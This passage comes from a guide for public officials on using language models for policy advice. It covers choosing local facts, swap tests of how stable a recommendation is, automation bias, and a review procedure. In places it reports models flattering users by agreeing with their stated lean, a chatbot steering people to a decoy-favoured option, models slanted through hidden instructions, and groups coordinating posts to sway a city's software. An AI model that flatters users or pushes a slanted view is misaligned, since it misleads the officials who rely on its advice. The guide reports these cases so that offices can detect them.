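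One remedy is to collect comparable information from every side. Hall, in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, points to European voting-advice websites, which set out every party's position on the same questions. An office can do this on a small scale by sending the same five questions about the car park to the housing, transport and finance departments and to each group with an interest in it, then giving the model all the replies in the same format.

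### Connecting a model to the office's own files

An office that connects a model to its shared drive avoids partisan websites, but the files have their own biases. Retrieval systems generally look for passages that resemble the question. If someone asks about Market Street, the system is more likely to retrieve a detailed plan for a square there than the one-line minute recording that the council rejected the plan in 2016. The model may then recommend the square and cite pages from a plan that has been out of use for ten years.

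The number of files on each side of a question mostly reflects who writes reports. Suppose the transport department has produced forty papers on parking and the housing department has sent one email about the waiting list. A search will mostly return the transport department's view, and the model may describe it as the town's. People who have never answered a consultation will not appear, and the prompt will contain no sign that they are missing.

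Organised groups can also deliberately change the balance. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which residents of a waterfront district document flooding through tests in their homes and interviews with neighbours. They coordinate their posts on a city forum so that the city's software will recommend rain gardens. The city should want their evidence, which may be excellent. But another district could flood just as badly and have no one to organise the tests, and a tool that learned from the forum would recommend the rain gardens for the first district.

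It helps to give the model a small folder of documents for each decision instead of the whole drive. Someone who knows the subject should choose the documents and label the top of every section with the document's status (adopted, draft, rejected or replaced). A note on the first page may not be enough, because retrieval often gives the model only a few paragraphs. The same person should add a short list of the groups and departments absent from the folder. The official should then ask which documents the answer relied on, with their dates and authors, and open the important ones.

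### What to supply and in what form

For most policy questions, one or two pages of well-chosen facts will help more than a large collection of reports. The middle column below gives invented facts about Market Street, and the last column gives an assumption the model might make without each fact.

| Kind of fact | Example for the car park | What the model might assume without it |
|---|---|---|
| Law and powers | A covenant forbids building on the site until 2031; the county, not the town, runs the buses | The town can sell the site for housing now and add a bus route |
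| Budget | The town has €400,000 left for building projects next year | The town can pay €900,000 for a square |
| Current services | The car park is full on market days and half empty on others; the next one is 600 metres away, uphill | Demand is the same all week and drivers can easily park elsewhere |
| Population | A third of the people within a ten-minute walk are over 65 | The area resembles an average town |
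| Past attempts | A weekend closure in 2017 ended after six weeks because delivery vans blocked the high street | A weekend closure is a new and cheap idea |
| Affected groups | Stallholders, carers who visit the day centre, and families waiting for low-rent homes, whom nobody has yet asked | Shopkeepers and visitors are the main people affected |
| Date of each fact | The income figure is from 2019; the parking count is from June 2026 | Everything in the prompt is current |

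The official should give the model the relevant law and legal powers first, because they can rule out an option altogether. The covenant rules out the housing scheme until 2031, however well it scores. The official should paste in the exact clause, since "there are restrictions on the site" doesn't specify what they are.

An out-of-date figure can reverse a recommendation. Suppose the car park earned €150,000 in 2019 but now earns €90,000 a year, because a supermarket with free parking has opened. Over ten years, the old figure gives €1.5 million, more than the housing association's offer of €1.2 million. The new figure gives €0.9 million, which is less. If the council wanted the most money, a model given the old figure would recommend the wrong option even though its arithmetic was correct.

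Each fact should have its own line, with its source, its date and the area it covers. Opinions belong in the list too if each is attributed, for example "the traders' association expects sales to fall". The list should also include what the office doesn't know, because a model given no figure for evening use may supply a typical one. The official can then tell the model to base every claim about the town on the list and to mark anything it adds from general knowledge.

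Adding context can also make the advice worse. Telling the model which minister will read the advice can reverse a verdict that should depend on the evidence. The choice of facts can have the same effect when the person choosing them already favours an option. The list of facts, like the list of affected groups, should therefore be written before the first prompt, and a colleague from another department should add to it.

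### What nobody has written down

Some of the most useful local knowledge is not in any file. A parking attendant may know that the bays by the east wall flood after heavy rain, and that carers use the ones by the gate every morning because the people they look after cannot walk from the street. The parking count records only that the bays were occupied. The attendant has never written this down because nobody asked and it seems too obvious to mention.

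Other knowledge stays unwritten for good reasons. Staff may not want to record that they ignore a rule because enforcing it would hurt people. A housing officer can often tell which landlords will find an excuse to refuse a tenant on benefits, but could not name them in a report without proof. Trust is also hard to record. Residents may reject a sound proposal because the same department broke a promise to them years ago, and the file on that project may describe it as a success.

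Models reproduce this kind of knowledge poorly. In Gao, Cranshaw and Thebault-Spieker's *A Turing Test for "Localness"* (2025), people judging whether answers came from someone local often found the models' answers "researched" and lacking in personal experience. Their errors also showed a gap between having information about a place and understanding how it applies there. Adding census tables to the prompt would not close that gap, because they are researched knowledge too.

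Asking about particular events is usually the best way to get local knowledge. "When did the car park last cause you a problem, and what did you do?" is more likely to bring out the flooded bays than "What do you know about the car park?", which will produce a short answer. The official should visit the site with the attendant on a market day and an ordinary day, and ask who has a special arrangement. It also helps to show front-line staff the model's draft advice and ask what would go wrong if the town followed it, because people find it easier to correct a specific mistake than to list everything they know.

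Community organisations can reach residents who don't answer surveys. *Come to us first* (2024), a study of partnerships between such organisations and AI developers, found that the organisations supplied data, local expertise and access to the people concerned. Their technology partners did not see much of the work this took. An office that wants a tenants' group to interview thirty families should pay the group for its time and ask early enough for the answers to change the list of options.

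When more people are consulted, a model can help sort what they say. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) describes a school district that received about 8,400 survey responses and recorded about 170 hours of feedback sessions. People and a model together turned the resulting 15,104 quotes into narrative summaries meant to preserve residents' voices and the variety of their views. An office that does this should keep the quotes linked to the summary, so that an official who reads that parents worry about transport can find, for example, that some meant late buses and others a dangerous crossing.

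Before any of this goes into a prompt, the person who said it should read the written version and agree to its use. Gao and colleagues warn in *LocalBench* that people share local knowledge in a particular setting and may not want an AI system to reuse it. The note about the carers, for instance, could reveal who in the street is ill. The official can shorten it to "about six disabled residents depend on the bays by the gate". If even that reveals too much, the official can leave it out and invite the attendant to the meeting where the council discusses the advice.

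## Testing whether a recommendation is stable

Even when an official supplies the right local facts and words the question neutrally, a single answer doesn't show whether the recommendation is stable. Another run, or a small change to the prompt, might have produced a different one. Officials can test this by asking again under controlled conditions, as researchers did when they used real cases from St. Louis, Missouri, to have models decide which homeless households should get help first.

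### Ranking households for homelessness services

In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) used questionnaires from 1,584 households that sought help between 2021 and 2024. The questions cover matters such as health, safety, time in prison and where people sleep. Local services convert the answers into a vulnerability score, which informs caseworkers' decisions but does not determine them.

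To keep the data confidential, the researchers ran two small models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, on their own computers. Models rank long lists poorly, so each model compared two households at a time and a program combined the choices into a ranking. For the 325 single adults, the program drew about 40% of the 52,650 possible pairs at random. The researchers ran the whole process twice with each model and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which, like Kendall's tau, is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

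| Group | Households | Llama's two rankings | DeepSeek's two rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

At these levels, a household near the top of one list could easily be near the bottom of the other. Sampling may explain some of the difference, because each run compared a different set of pairs. But each single adult took part in about 130 comparisons per run, so a model that applied the same criteria each time should have produced similar lists. The criteria seem to have shifted between runs. For example, living in a car moved families slightly in one direction in Llama's ranking in one run, and more strongly in the opposite direction in the next. Questions that people had left blank also affected the rankings.

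The models' rankings correlated only weakly with the official scores (between −0.20 and 0.22). Critics say the main official score is biased and oversimplifies people's needs, so disagreeing with it does not prove the models wrong. Pokharel and colleagues therefore also checked which households had received intensive housing support. In pairs of single adults where only one had received it, the official score ranked the recipient higher 69% of the time, Llama about 62% and DeepSeek about 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. For families and young people, neither the scores nor the models did much better than guessing. Support also depends on which homes are free, so no ranking could predict it well.

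### What explicit risk information changed

In a second experiment, Pokharel and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, ten published pairs of household profiles. For each pair, the model had to assign one household to long-term supported housing and the other to an emergency shelter. Each model made every choice ten times. In an earlier study, 458 members of the public had judged the same pairs.

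When the models were given only the profiles, they usually made the same choice each time for a given pair. But they followed no clear rule across the pairs. Much like the public, they sometimes favoured the household at higher risk of becoming homeless again and sometimes the one at lower risk.

The researchers then replaced the profiles with estimates of that risk (low, medium or high) from a separate statistical model. Each language model now applied one rule very consistently. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the place to the household at higher risk, and the other seven gave it to the one at lower risk. When the models saw both the profiles and the estimates, most moved towards the rule they had followed with the estimates alone. Asking them to write their own prediction first made little difference.

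The risk estimates therefore made the advice steadier, but most models came to follow a rule that conflicts with the "vulnerability first" principle of American homelessness services. Either rule is defensible, because a scarce place might do the most good for someone likely to keep a home, or might be owed to the person in most danger. A test of consistency alone would not show which rule the models followed.

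The steady choices in the second experiment do not refute the finding that rankings were unstable in the first. The second experiment used mostly larger models, only ten pairs, and profiles much shorter than the first experiment's questionnaire of up to 54 questions. Current models may rank households more steadily than the two small ones did, but an office would have to test that on its own cases.

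### Contradictions within a ranking

The same team returned to the St. Louis households, and added emergency hospital patients, in a follow-up study. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, separated changes between runs from contradictions within one. A model contradicts itself if it puts household A before B, B before C, and C before A, because no ranking can respect all three choices. A measure from 1940 counts these circular triples:

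consistency = 1 − (circular triples found / largest number possible)

Thirty households make 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and at most 1,120 of those triples can be circular. A model with no contradictions scores 1, and one that chose at random in every pair would average about 0.09.

Llama contradicted itself least of three small models in all four sets of cases. Qwen's rankings changed least between runs in all four sets, but it contradicted itself most in three of them. An office that checked only for contradictions, or only for changes between runs, would have chosen a model without knowing its main weakness.

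Pokharel and colleagues suggest comparing every pair among about 30 representative cases before ranking hundreds. More comparisons will not help if the model often contradicts itself, but they may if it rarely does and its rankings still differ between runs. Checking for contradictions and for differences between runs would not detect a consistent bias, such as always ranking people alphabetically.

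### A test for policy recommendations

Most policy questions involve a few options, so an office can use a simpler procedure based on what Helming and Marsh call a swap test. The office asks the same question again with one feature changed and checks whether the recommendation changes. Helming and Marsh suggest changing the audience or the stated concern, but the test works for other features too.

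1. Write down the goal and the options, and allow the answers "none of these" and "I need more information". Decide in advance what will count as a reversal, which will usually be a new first choice.
2. Send the same prompt at least five times, each time in a new conversation with any memory feature switched off.
3. Change one feature and send the new prompt the same number of times. The features to try are the wording, the order of the options, the audience, the name on a source, the user's stated lean, the local facts and the model.
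4. Record the first choice and the full ranking from every answer, with the exact prompt and model version. Kendall's tau will show changes below first place.
5. Trace each reversal to its cause. Undo the change to see whether the original answer returns, then reintroduce the change in parts.

The repeats in step 2 are needed to measure how much the answers vary by chance. In Zhang and colleagues' study of gain and loss wording, two answers to the same wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for answers to different wordings. Chance therefore accounted for only about a fifth of the disagreement between the wordings.

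In step 5, an official who wants to know whether a fact matters should change the fact and ask again, rather than ask the model what would have changed its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can answer that question. Seven models made predictions, such as whether a person of a given age and education earned more than $50,000, and then altered the details so that their prediction would change. With no further instruction, they made needlessly large alterations. In almost half of the cases where OpenAI's o3 had to make a house expensive enough to change its prediction, it raised every feature to the maximum. When the models were asked for the smallest change that would work, only 36% of their altered income cases changed the prediction in a new conversation.

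### A worked example

In this invented example, a town can afford one project to help people in its outer districts get to work and appointments: an evening bus, taxi vouchers or a cycle lane. An official tests three models with four wordings of the question and two levels of local detail, and runs each combination five times, for a total of 3 × 4 × 2 × 5 = 120 answers.

The short prompt gives only the cost of each project and the population. The detailed prompt adds a page of local facts, including that the bus company has no drivers for evening shifts until next autumn. The plain wording lists the bus first and the cycle lane last. Each of the other three wordings changes one thing in the plain wording. The table shows the first choices in each set of five runs.

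| Local detail | Wording | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Plain | Bus 5 | Bus 5 | Bus 4, vouchers 1 |
| Short | Options in reverse order | Bus 5 | Bus 5 | Lane 4, vouchers 1 |
| Short | Official favours the lane | Bus 5 | Lane 5 | Lane 5 |
| Short | For the climate committee | Bus 4, lane 1 | Lane 4, bus 1 | Lane 3, bus 2 |
| Full page | Plain | Vouchers 5 | Vouchers 5 | Bus 3, vouchers 2 |
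| Full page | Options in reverse order | Vouchers 5 | Vouchers 5 | Lane 4, vouchers 1 |
| Full page | Official favours the lane | Vouchers 5 | Lane 4, vouchers 1 | Lane 4, bus 1 |
| Full page | For the climate committee | Lane 4, vouchers 1 | Lane 5 | Lane 3, vouchers 2 |

With the plain wording, Models A and B switched from recommending the bus to recommending the vouchers when the page of facts was added. The official adds the facts to the short prompt one at a time and finds that the driver shortage alone causes the switch. A driver shortage is a good reason to change the advice, if it is real.

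Model B also agreed with the official's stated preference in nine of ten answers, while Model A never did. Model B's support for the cycle lane in those answers is therefore not evidence for building it.

Given the full page, these two models recommended the lane to the climate committee. To find out why, the official removes the committee's name and states a goal instead. If both models choose the lane when the goal is to cut car trips and the vouchers when the goal is to help people who cannot drive, the reversal comes from a value they inferred from the committee's name.

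Model C tended to pick whichever option came first. It also recommended the bus in four answers despite being told in the prompt that there were no drivers.

A smaller test would start from one prompt and change one feature at a time. That takes seven prompts and 35 answers, but it can miss effects that appear only in combination. If the official had started from Model A with the plain wording and the short prompt, they would have found the effect of the driver shortage but missed Model B's deference and almost all of the committee's influence on Model A. An office with little time should start from the prompt with the full facts, because it intends to rely on that one.

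### Why a total can mislead

The cycle lane was the first choice in 46 of the 120 answers, the bus in 40 and the vouchers in 34. But none of the 30 answers to the plain wording chose the lane. It leads overall because two of the four wordings hinted at it and a third listed it first, so a council paper that called it the models' most frequent recommendation could mislead readers. If the official had tested a wording that leaned towards vouchers and one that asked for a briefing for the health committee, the vouchers might have led.

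The total also obscures the choice between two goals, cutting car trips and helping people who cannot drive, because it combines the answers written for each. A council that prefers one goal will find the answers for that goal more useful on their own.

Even the majority answer across repeats of a single question can be unstable. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) compared the most common answers that GPT-4.1 mini gave to difficult science questions under two sampling conditions. The answer differed between the conditions for 40% of the questions, and still differed for 17% of those on which at least 98% of the first set of answers had agreed.

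### What a small test can show

If a model gives the same recommendation in 20 independent runs, then at the usual 95% confidence level, the true share of runs that would give a different one could still be as high as about 14%. If p is that share, the chance of seeing no different answers in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 14% and 20 runs, that is 0.86²⁰, or about 5%.

A model that gives five identical answers, as in many cells of the table, could still give a different answer up to 45% of the time. For larger tests, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a shortcut to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. If an event has not occurred in n trials, and n is more than 30, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. Sixty matching answers therefore lower the limit to 5%, and 300 lower it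 to 1%.

Small tests detect large effects more reliably than small ones. If a change in the prompt made no difference, a reversal from five answers for the bus to five for the lane would happen less than 1% of the time. A shift from four of five answers for the bus to four of five for the lane is much weaker evidence, since a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The table also contains 72 pairs of cells that differ in a single feature, so some pairs will show different results by chance. An official should rerun a surprising comparison with 20 answers on each side before acting on it.

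These limits apply only to the prompts tested. Twenty runs of one wording provide almost no information about another wording. Runs count as independent only if each is a separate conversation.

### Acting on the result

If the recommendation stays the same throughout, the official can move on to checking its facts and reasons. A recommendation that doesn't change when the question is reworded may still not address a shopkeeper's objection. Helming and Marsh's fictional officials also ask the chatbot to criticise their shortlist from the viewpoint of small business owners, then of commuters.

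If the recommendation depends on a value judgment, the official should take the choice to the people with authority to make it, and not keep rewording the prompt until the answers favour one option. In the paper for the invented town's council, the official could write that the lane is the better option for cutting car trips and the vouchers are better for helping people who cannot drive.

If the recommendation depends on a fact, someone should check it. The official could ask the bus company when it expects to have drivers and whether a higher subsidy would bring the date forward. If the answer remains uncertain, the advice can be conditional, with vouchers for a year and then a review of the bus once the company has recruited drivers.

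When models give different recommendations, the official should compare the reasons in each answer. One answer may include a cost that the others omit, which makes the disagreement a question of fact. Another may just agree with the user, as Model B's did. If neither explains the difference, the paper should report the disagreement, and local experts should decide how much weight to give each answer.

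The official should give no weight to erratic recommendations like Model C's, though some of the model's arguments may still be worth checking. The official can first try removing the cue that changes the answer. For gain and loss wording, that means writing every probability in the same form. Zhang and colleagues found this far more effective than telling the model to ignore the wording, after which 22.8% of answers still changed. If the answers still vary, the options may serve the stated goal almost equally well, and the council could reasonably choose the one that is easiest to reverse.

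### Automated checks and their cost

Software can run much of this test. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, built a system that checks a choice between two options in four stages:

1. It repeats the original question ten times.
2. It rewords the question without changing the decision, for instance by swapping the options or asking which is worse instead of which is better.
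3. It narrows the context. Advice about managers, for example, becomes advice about HR managers.
4. It widens or shifts the context, for example from managers to all employees.

A small model writes the variations. Not counting its requests, the check takes about 31 requests per recommendation, including the one for the first answer. Comparing three options in pairs would take about 93. Vardi and Sedoc call the method lightweight but give no price. For a policy decision, staff time is likely to cost more than the requests, since reading 120 answers at a minute each takes two hours.

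Seven models each answered 100 questions about everyday and professional choices. GPT-5.6 Sol changed its answer to 25 of them when the question was repeated or reworded, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 30 and Llama 3.1 8B to 81. Even GPT-5.6 Sol kept the same answer through all four stages of the test on only 36 questions.

A change in the third or fourth stage is not necessarily a fault. If the advice changes for HR managers, the official needs to know which kind of manager the decision concerns. If it changes for employees in general, the original advice may still be sound for managers but should not go into a policy for all staff.

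Asking a model how confident it is would take fewer queries than repeating and rewording the question, but it is a poor substitute. When asked whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets at a 100-seat venue or 750 at a 1,000-seat venue, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini both reported 100% confidence in their choice, then changed it when the system repeated and reworded the question.

There is encouraging but indirect evidence that the system measures how far advice can be trusted. For six of the seven models, people agreed with each other significantly more on questions where the model's answer was more stable. The system was also tested on a separate set of 40 questions, using judgements made in advance, either by experts or with expert review, of how stable each answer should be. Its verdicts matched these judgements exactly in 30% to 60% of cases, depending on the model, compared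 with 25% expected by chance.

The variations are also generic, and any that the system doesn't test can only make advice look more dependable than it is. Vardi and Sedoc suggest letting decision-makers add their own. For example, a bus driver might add "What if it snows?", which a general-purpose model could easily omit.

### Stable answers can be wrong

Repeating a question cannot show that the recommendation is correct, however many times it is done. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to select genes from a table of laboratory results, a task for which a standard statistical method supplies a reference answer. The models often made nearly the same selection every time, but it matched the reference answer poorly.

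Consistency is still some evidence of accuracy on easier tasks. Across 8,000 runs in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), models that worked through a task the same way each time were more often right. But on the hardest tasks, 52 of the 61 consistent cases were scored as wrong, and the study classifies about 70% of those as real commitments to a wrong answer. The hardest tasks were defined as the ones most models failed, so a high error rate was to be expected. Still, an official who asks about an unusual local problem may also get the same mistake every time.

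Models A and B recommended taxi vouchers in all ten answers to the plain question with the full page of facts. They would probably have done so even if the town had only two taxis that could carry a wheelchair, because the prompt did not include that information. Repeating the prompt another hundred times would not have revealed the shortage, though calling the taxi firm might have.

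## Keeping the judgement with the official

An official who finds the model's recommendation convincing may see no need to call the taxi firm, while one who distrusts models may ignore good advice. Most experiments on how people respond to a model's advice used members of the public, so the results may not fully apply to officials.

### When advice helps and when it misleads

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company that began as a unit of the UK government, ran one of the larger trials in August 2025. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes how 3,793 adults in the UK and the US made a series of short decisions in one of four randomly assigned groups:

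- The first group had no model.
- The second could click to consult a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.
- The third had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering.
- The fourth also had to send a message, but to a chatbot with instructions to ask questions and not give answers.

Each decision came in two versions, which differed in a detail that should not have affected the answer. The gap between the answers to the two versions therefore measures the bias. The table compares the first and third groups.

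| Bias | What differed between the versions | Gap with no model | Gap when people had to consult it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Whether a club had already spent £300 or £30 on the worse of two meeting rooms | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias | Whether a taxi driver's sensible choice of route had happened to end well or badly | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring | Whether people saw the random number 100 or 50,000 before estimating daily births in the US | 24,000 births | 2,000 births |
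| Decoy effect | Whether a list of magazine subscriptions included one that was clearly poor value | about 10 points | about 30 points |

The chatbot reduced the first three biases but tripled the decoy effect. It correctly explained that the poor-value subscription pushes buyers towards the expensive package, then recommended the expensive package as the most logical choice.

The chatbot that only asked questions did not significantly reduce any of the four biases. When participants later faced two similar decisions without a model, those who had used a chatbot were no less biased than the others. People probably mostly followed a chatbot's answers and did not learn to reason better. Following the answer helps when it is right, as with the meeting room, but a policy question may have no right answer.

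BIT also reports that uneven dropout weakens the results. In the group without a model, 94% of people finished the survey, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the chatbot and 65% of those whose chatbot asked questions. If the people who gave up were those who would have benefited least, the table overstates the chatbot's benefits. Under worst-case assumptions, some of the results could reverse.

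### What counts as good influence on a policy opinion

A model's influence on policy opinions is harder to judge, because people disagree about which opinions are right. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as the standard. In these polls, a random sample of citizens read balanced briefing material, discuss proposals in small groups and question competing experts. The organisers record participants' opinions before and after. Hewitt and colleagues count a model's influence as good if it moves opinions in the same direction as the polls did.

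They recruited 4,088 adults in the United States and took 65 proposals from four past polls, on subjects such as taxes, climate, voting and AI. Three-quarters of the participants discussed a set of these proposals with one of six models, and the rest talked to a model about travel. On a scale from 0 to 10, the opinions of those who discussed the proposals moved by an average of 0.94 points on general political issues and 1.30 on AI. These averages count movement in either direction, and some of it would probably have happened anyway, because people don't always answer the same question the same way.

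Across the proposals, the average shifts among people who discussed them with a model tended to match those in the polls. The shifts among people who had talked about travel did not, so discussing the proposals seems to have caused the match. The polls had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, by 0.31 points on average, but the conversations with models did not. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may agree with their users more than political opponents do, though they did not test this.

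These findings are mildly reassuring, because they suggest that where the six models shifted people's opinions, informed discussion would have shifted them the same way. However, more than half of the proposals concerned how chatbots should behave, and none concerned a decision in a particular town. A model could also move opinions in the same direction as a poll's discussions without giving people the reasons they would have heard from each other.

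A model with a deliberate slant can change how people divide public money. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as a mayor dividing a budget between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Participants proposed a division, discussed it with GPT-3.5 and then made a final choice. Hidden instructions made the model liberal, conservative or neutral.

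Democrats who talked to the conservative model moved an average of 8.4% of the budget out of education and welfare, and Republicans who talked to the liberal model moved the same share into them. Participants who noticed the slant were influenced about as much as the others, while those who said they knew more about AI were influenced slightly less. The researchers used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and slanted it on purpose, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots today. But whoever controls the standing instructions for an office's chatbot could slant it in the same way.

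*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that models are less persuasive when people see them as politically biased. Warning officials about bias beforehand could therefore protect them from a slanted model, but it could also make them dismiss an accurate correction.

Advice that people like doesn't always change what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups. People may hold firmer views about giving away real money than about dividing an imaginary city's budget.

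### How far this applies to officials

All the experiments above tested members of the general public. There is little research on officials, and most of it doesn't measure how a language model's advice affects their decisions. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found in *Just Like I Thought* that officials who deal directly with the public trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their own judgement, but the study predates advice from language models. *GenAI* examines Italian policymakers' preferences for AI-written summaries of evidence, not the decisions they make after reading one. No published experiment appears to have given ministers or other elected politicians a language model's policy advice and measured what they decided.

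Politicians may respond much as the public does. *The Democratic Dilemma Among Elites* (2025), which is not about AI, found that legislators learned and used information much as the public did and reasoned no better. By the time they voted on a bill, though, their beliefs about it were accurate, which the study attributes to the legislature's institutions and processes. If the same is true of advice from models, an office's procedures will protect it more than the reader's good sense will.

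### Automation bias in policy work

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Marsh quotes a 2025 paper by Medaglia that divides it into two kinds of error in policy evaluation. In an error of commission, people accept the machine's finding and set aside evidence against it. For example, a housing officer might warn that local landlords refuse tenants with vouchers, and the official might delete the warning because it conflicts with the model's favourable summary of vouchers. In an error of omission, people fail to look for a problem because the machine's output did not mention one, as when an official never asks about wheelchair taxis. This kind of error is harder to catch because the briefing contains nothing false.

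The best recent evidence from professionals comes from *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), which gave 125 caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult questions about food assistance. Caseworkers with no chatbot got 49% right. Others saw chatbot suggestions that the researchers had selected in advance to control how many were wrong. When at least 96% of the suggestions were right, the caseworkers' accuracy rose to 76%.

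Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where they cut accuracy from 75% to about 30%. That comparison included only four easy questions, so the exact figures are uncertain. The caseworkers also rejected some good advice. On hard questions, they were right only 68% of the time when the suggestion was correct. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04), and years of experience made little difference to their scores.

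The caseworkers' task was easier than an official's in one respect, because these questions had right answers that an expert could confirm. But officials may have more time to check, since the caseworkers spent less than a minute on a typical question. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the design of the tool and who is accountable for the result. An office can change at least who is accountable.

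### How a framing reaches the minister

A model's early choice of goal can remain unchanged through several rounds of careful checking. Suppose a junior official asks a model for the best way to reduce congestion, and it replies that a charge is the most efficient. The official writes a draft that compares a £5 charge, an £8 charge and a charge at rush hour only, and ends with a paragraph about buses. The manager checks the traffic figures, finds them sound and cuts the paragraph on buses to save space. A senior adviser then reduces the draft to one page and asks the minister how high the charge should be.

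The minister picks £5 to protect drivers on low incomes. Nobody has decided that efficiency matters more than a fair spread of costs, and the minister doesn't know that better buses were an option. Marsh warns that this can happen when chatbot answers are passed up to senior officials and then to ministers. A simple precaution is to keep the original question, the goal and the discarded options at the top of every version, however short it becomes.

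The problem gets worse with convergence, when several people receive similar advice from the same model and mistake it for independent agreement. If the transport, finance and planning departments all ask the same chatbot about congestion, all three may propose charging drivers. Their agreement will probably make the chief executive more confident in the proposal, even though it came from one chatbot.

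Giving each department a different model would probably help less than it seems. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how their six models changed people's opinions, even though people rated conversations with the models quite differently. The chief executive would learn more by asking each department for evidence of its own. A costing from the finance department's accounts is independent support for a charge, but a traffic estimate that all three papers took from the chatbot is not.

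### AlgorithmWatch's seven steps

Helming and Marsh designed a procedure to make this kind of influence visible. Officials who follow it treat a chatbot's output as "a first draft that reflects choices you didn't make" and show how they challenged or accepted those choices. The steps apply to a whole piece of work, such as a ministerial brief, not to every prompt.

1. **Scope.** Use the five questions listed earlier to decide whether the chatbot could influence the decision. If every answer is no, the remaining steps are unnecessary.
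2. **Owner and checker.** Name one person who does the work and answers for what it takes from the chatbot, and someone else to check it. The checker can be more senior or a specialist in AI accountability.
3. **Known risks.** Make sure both know how a chatbot can steer a conclusion, for instance by agreeing with the user or judging an argument by its source. Give them brief training and examples.
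4. **Challenge.** The owner varies the prompts (including with swap tests), asks colleagues from different backgrounds to write some, and consults experts and ordinary research sources.
5. **Short record.** The owner notes what the chatbot contributed, what the office accepted or doubted, and which other framings the owner explored.
6. **Check.** The checker reads the record with the finished work. If it does not show that the owner challenged the chatbot, and that this had an effect where needed, the work goes back.
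7. **Periodic review.** The team looks at a sample of outputs and records, notes repeated problems and updates its guidance.

In the guidelines' fictional transport department, the checker decides at step 6 that the chatbot may have influenced the shortlist too much. The owner wants to show the shortlist to a panel of experts, but the checker prefers to ask the experts for their own proposals first. The checker's approach is a good way to avoid convergence, because experts who see the shortlist may spend the meeting improving it instead of pointing out what it lacks.

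At step 7, the same department reviews six traffic briefs and finds that chatbots usually suggest congestion pricing first, sometimes even when the prompt mentions fairness. No single brief could have revealed that pattern. The team adds to its guidance a list of stakeholders and a warning about claims of expert consensus.

### A sample record

The record below is for the invented town choosing between an evening bus, taxi vouchers and a cycle lane. The guidelines do not require a template, so this is one possible format. The owner wrote the lists of stakeholders and trade-offs before asking any model.

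| Entry | What the owner wrote |
|---|---|
| Question | Which project would best help people in the outer districts reach work and appointments? |
| Owner and checker | R. Keane, transport officer; D. Osei, head of transport |
| Stakeholders (2 November, before any prompt) | Evening-shift workers: a way home after the last bus. Patients without cars: reaching the hospital on time. Wheelchair users: a vehicle they can board. Taxpayers: a predictable cost. |
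| Trade-offs (2 November, before any prompt) | Door-to-door trips for a few people or a regular service for many. Help this winter or a service that lasts. |
| Added after using the models | Students at evening classes, suggested by Model A. Fewer car trips as a rival goal, which came up when a prompt named the climate committee. |
| What the models contributed | The ranking in the first draft, with vouchers first, and the argument that vouchers could start soonest. The three options came from the office. |
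| Accepted | The bus cannot start yet. The bus company confirmed on 9 November that it has no evening drivers until next autumn. |
| Rejected | A claim that most towns of this size use vouchers, because no source supports it. All of Model C's rankings, because they followed the order of the options. |
| Other framings | Models A and B preferred the lane for cutting car trips and vouchers for helping people who cannot drive. The brief explains both. |
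| Checks without a model | Calls to both taxi firms. The town has two wheelchair taxis, and neither runs after 8 p.m. |
| What changed | The brief now recommends vouchers only if a firm agrees to run a wheelchair taxi in the evening, and includes the cost. |
| Checker's decision | Returned on 12 November because nobody had asked wheelchair users. Cleared on 19 November after a local disability group replied. |

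The first list of stakeholders is probably the most useful entry. The models had no information about the shortage of wheelchair taxis, but the list reminded the owner to ask the taxi firms. It also lets the checker see that reducing car trips was not one of the original aims, and ask whether the council wants that goal or whether it came only from the prompt.

The owner should send the two lists to the checker before opening the chatbot, as the official in the guidelines does. Otherwise, someone in a hurry could write them afterwards to match the model's answer. The lists should not name a favourite option, and the first prompt should not hint at one. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, the model tended to frame its advice in line with what people were already inclined to do.

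The owner's list will have gaps too. A transport officer may think of passengers but forget people who turned down a job because they could not get to it. A colleague from another department might notice the omission.

### Time, paperwork and checkers who lack expertise

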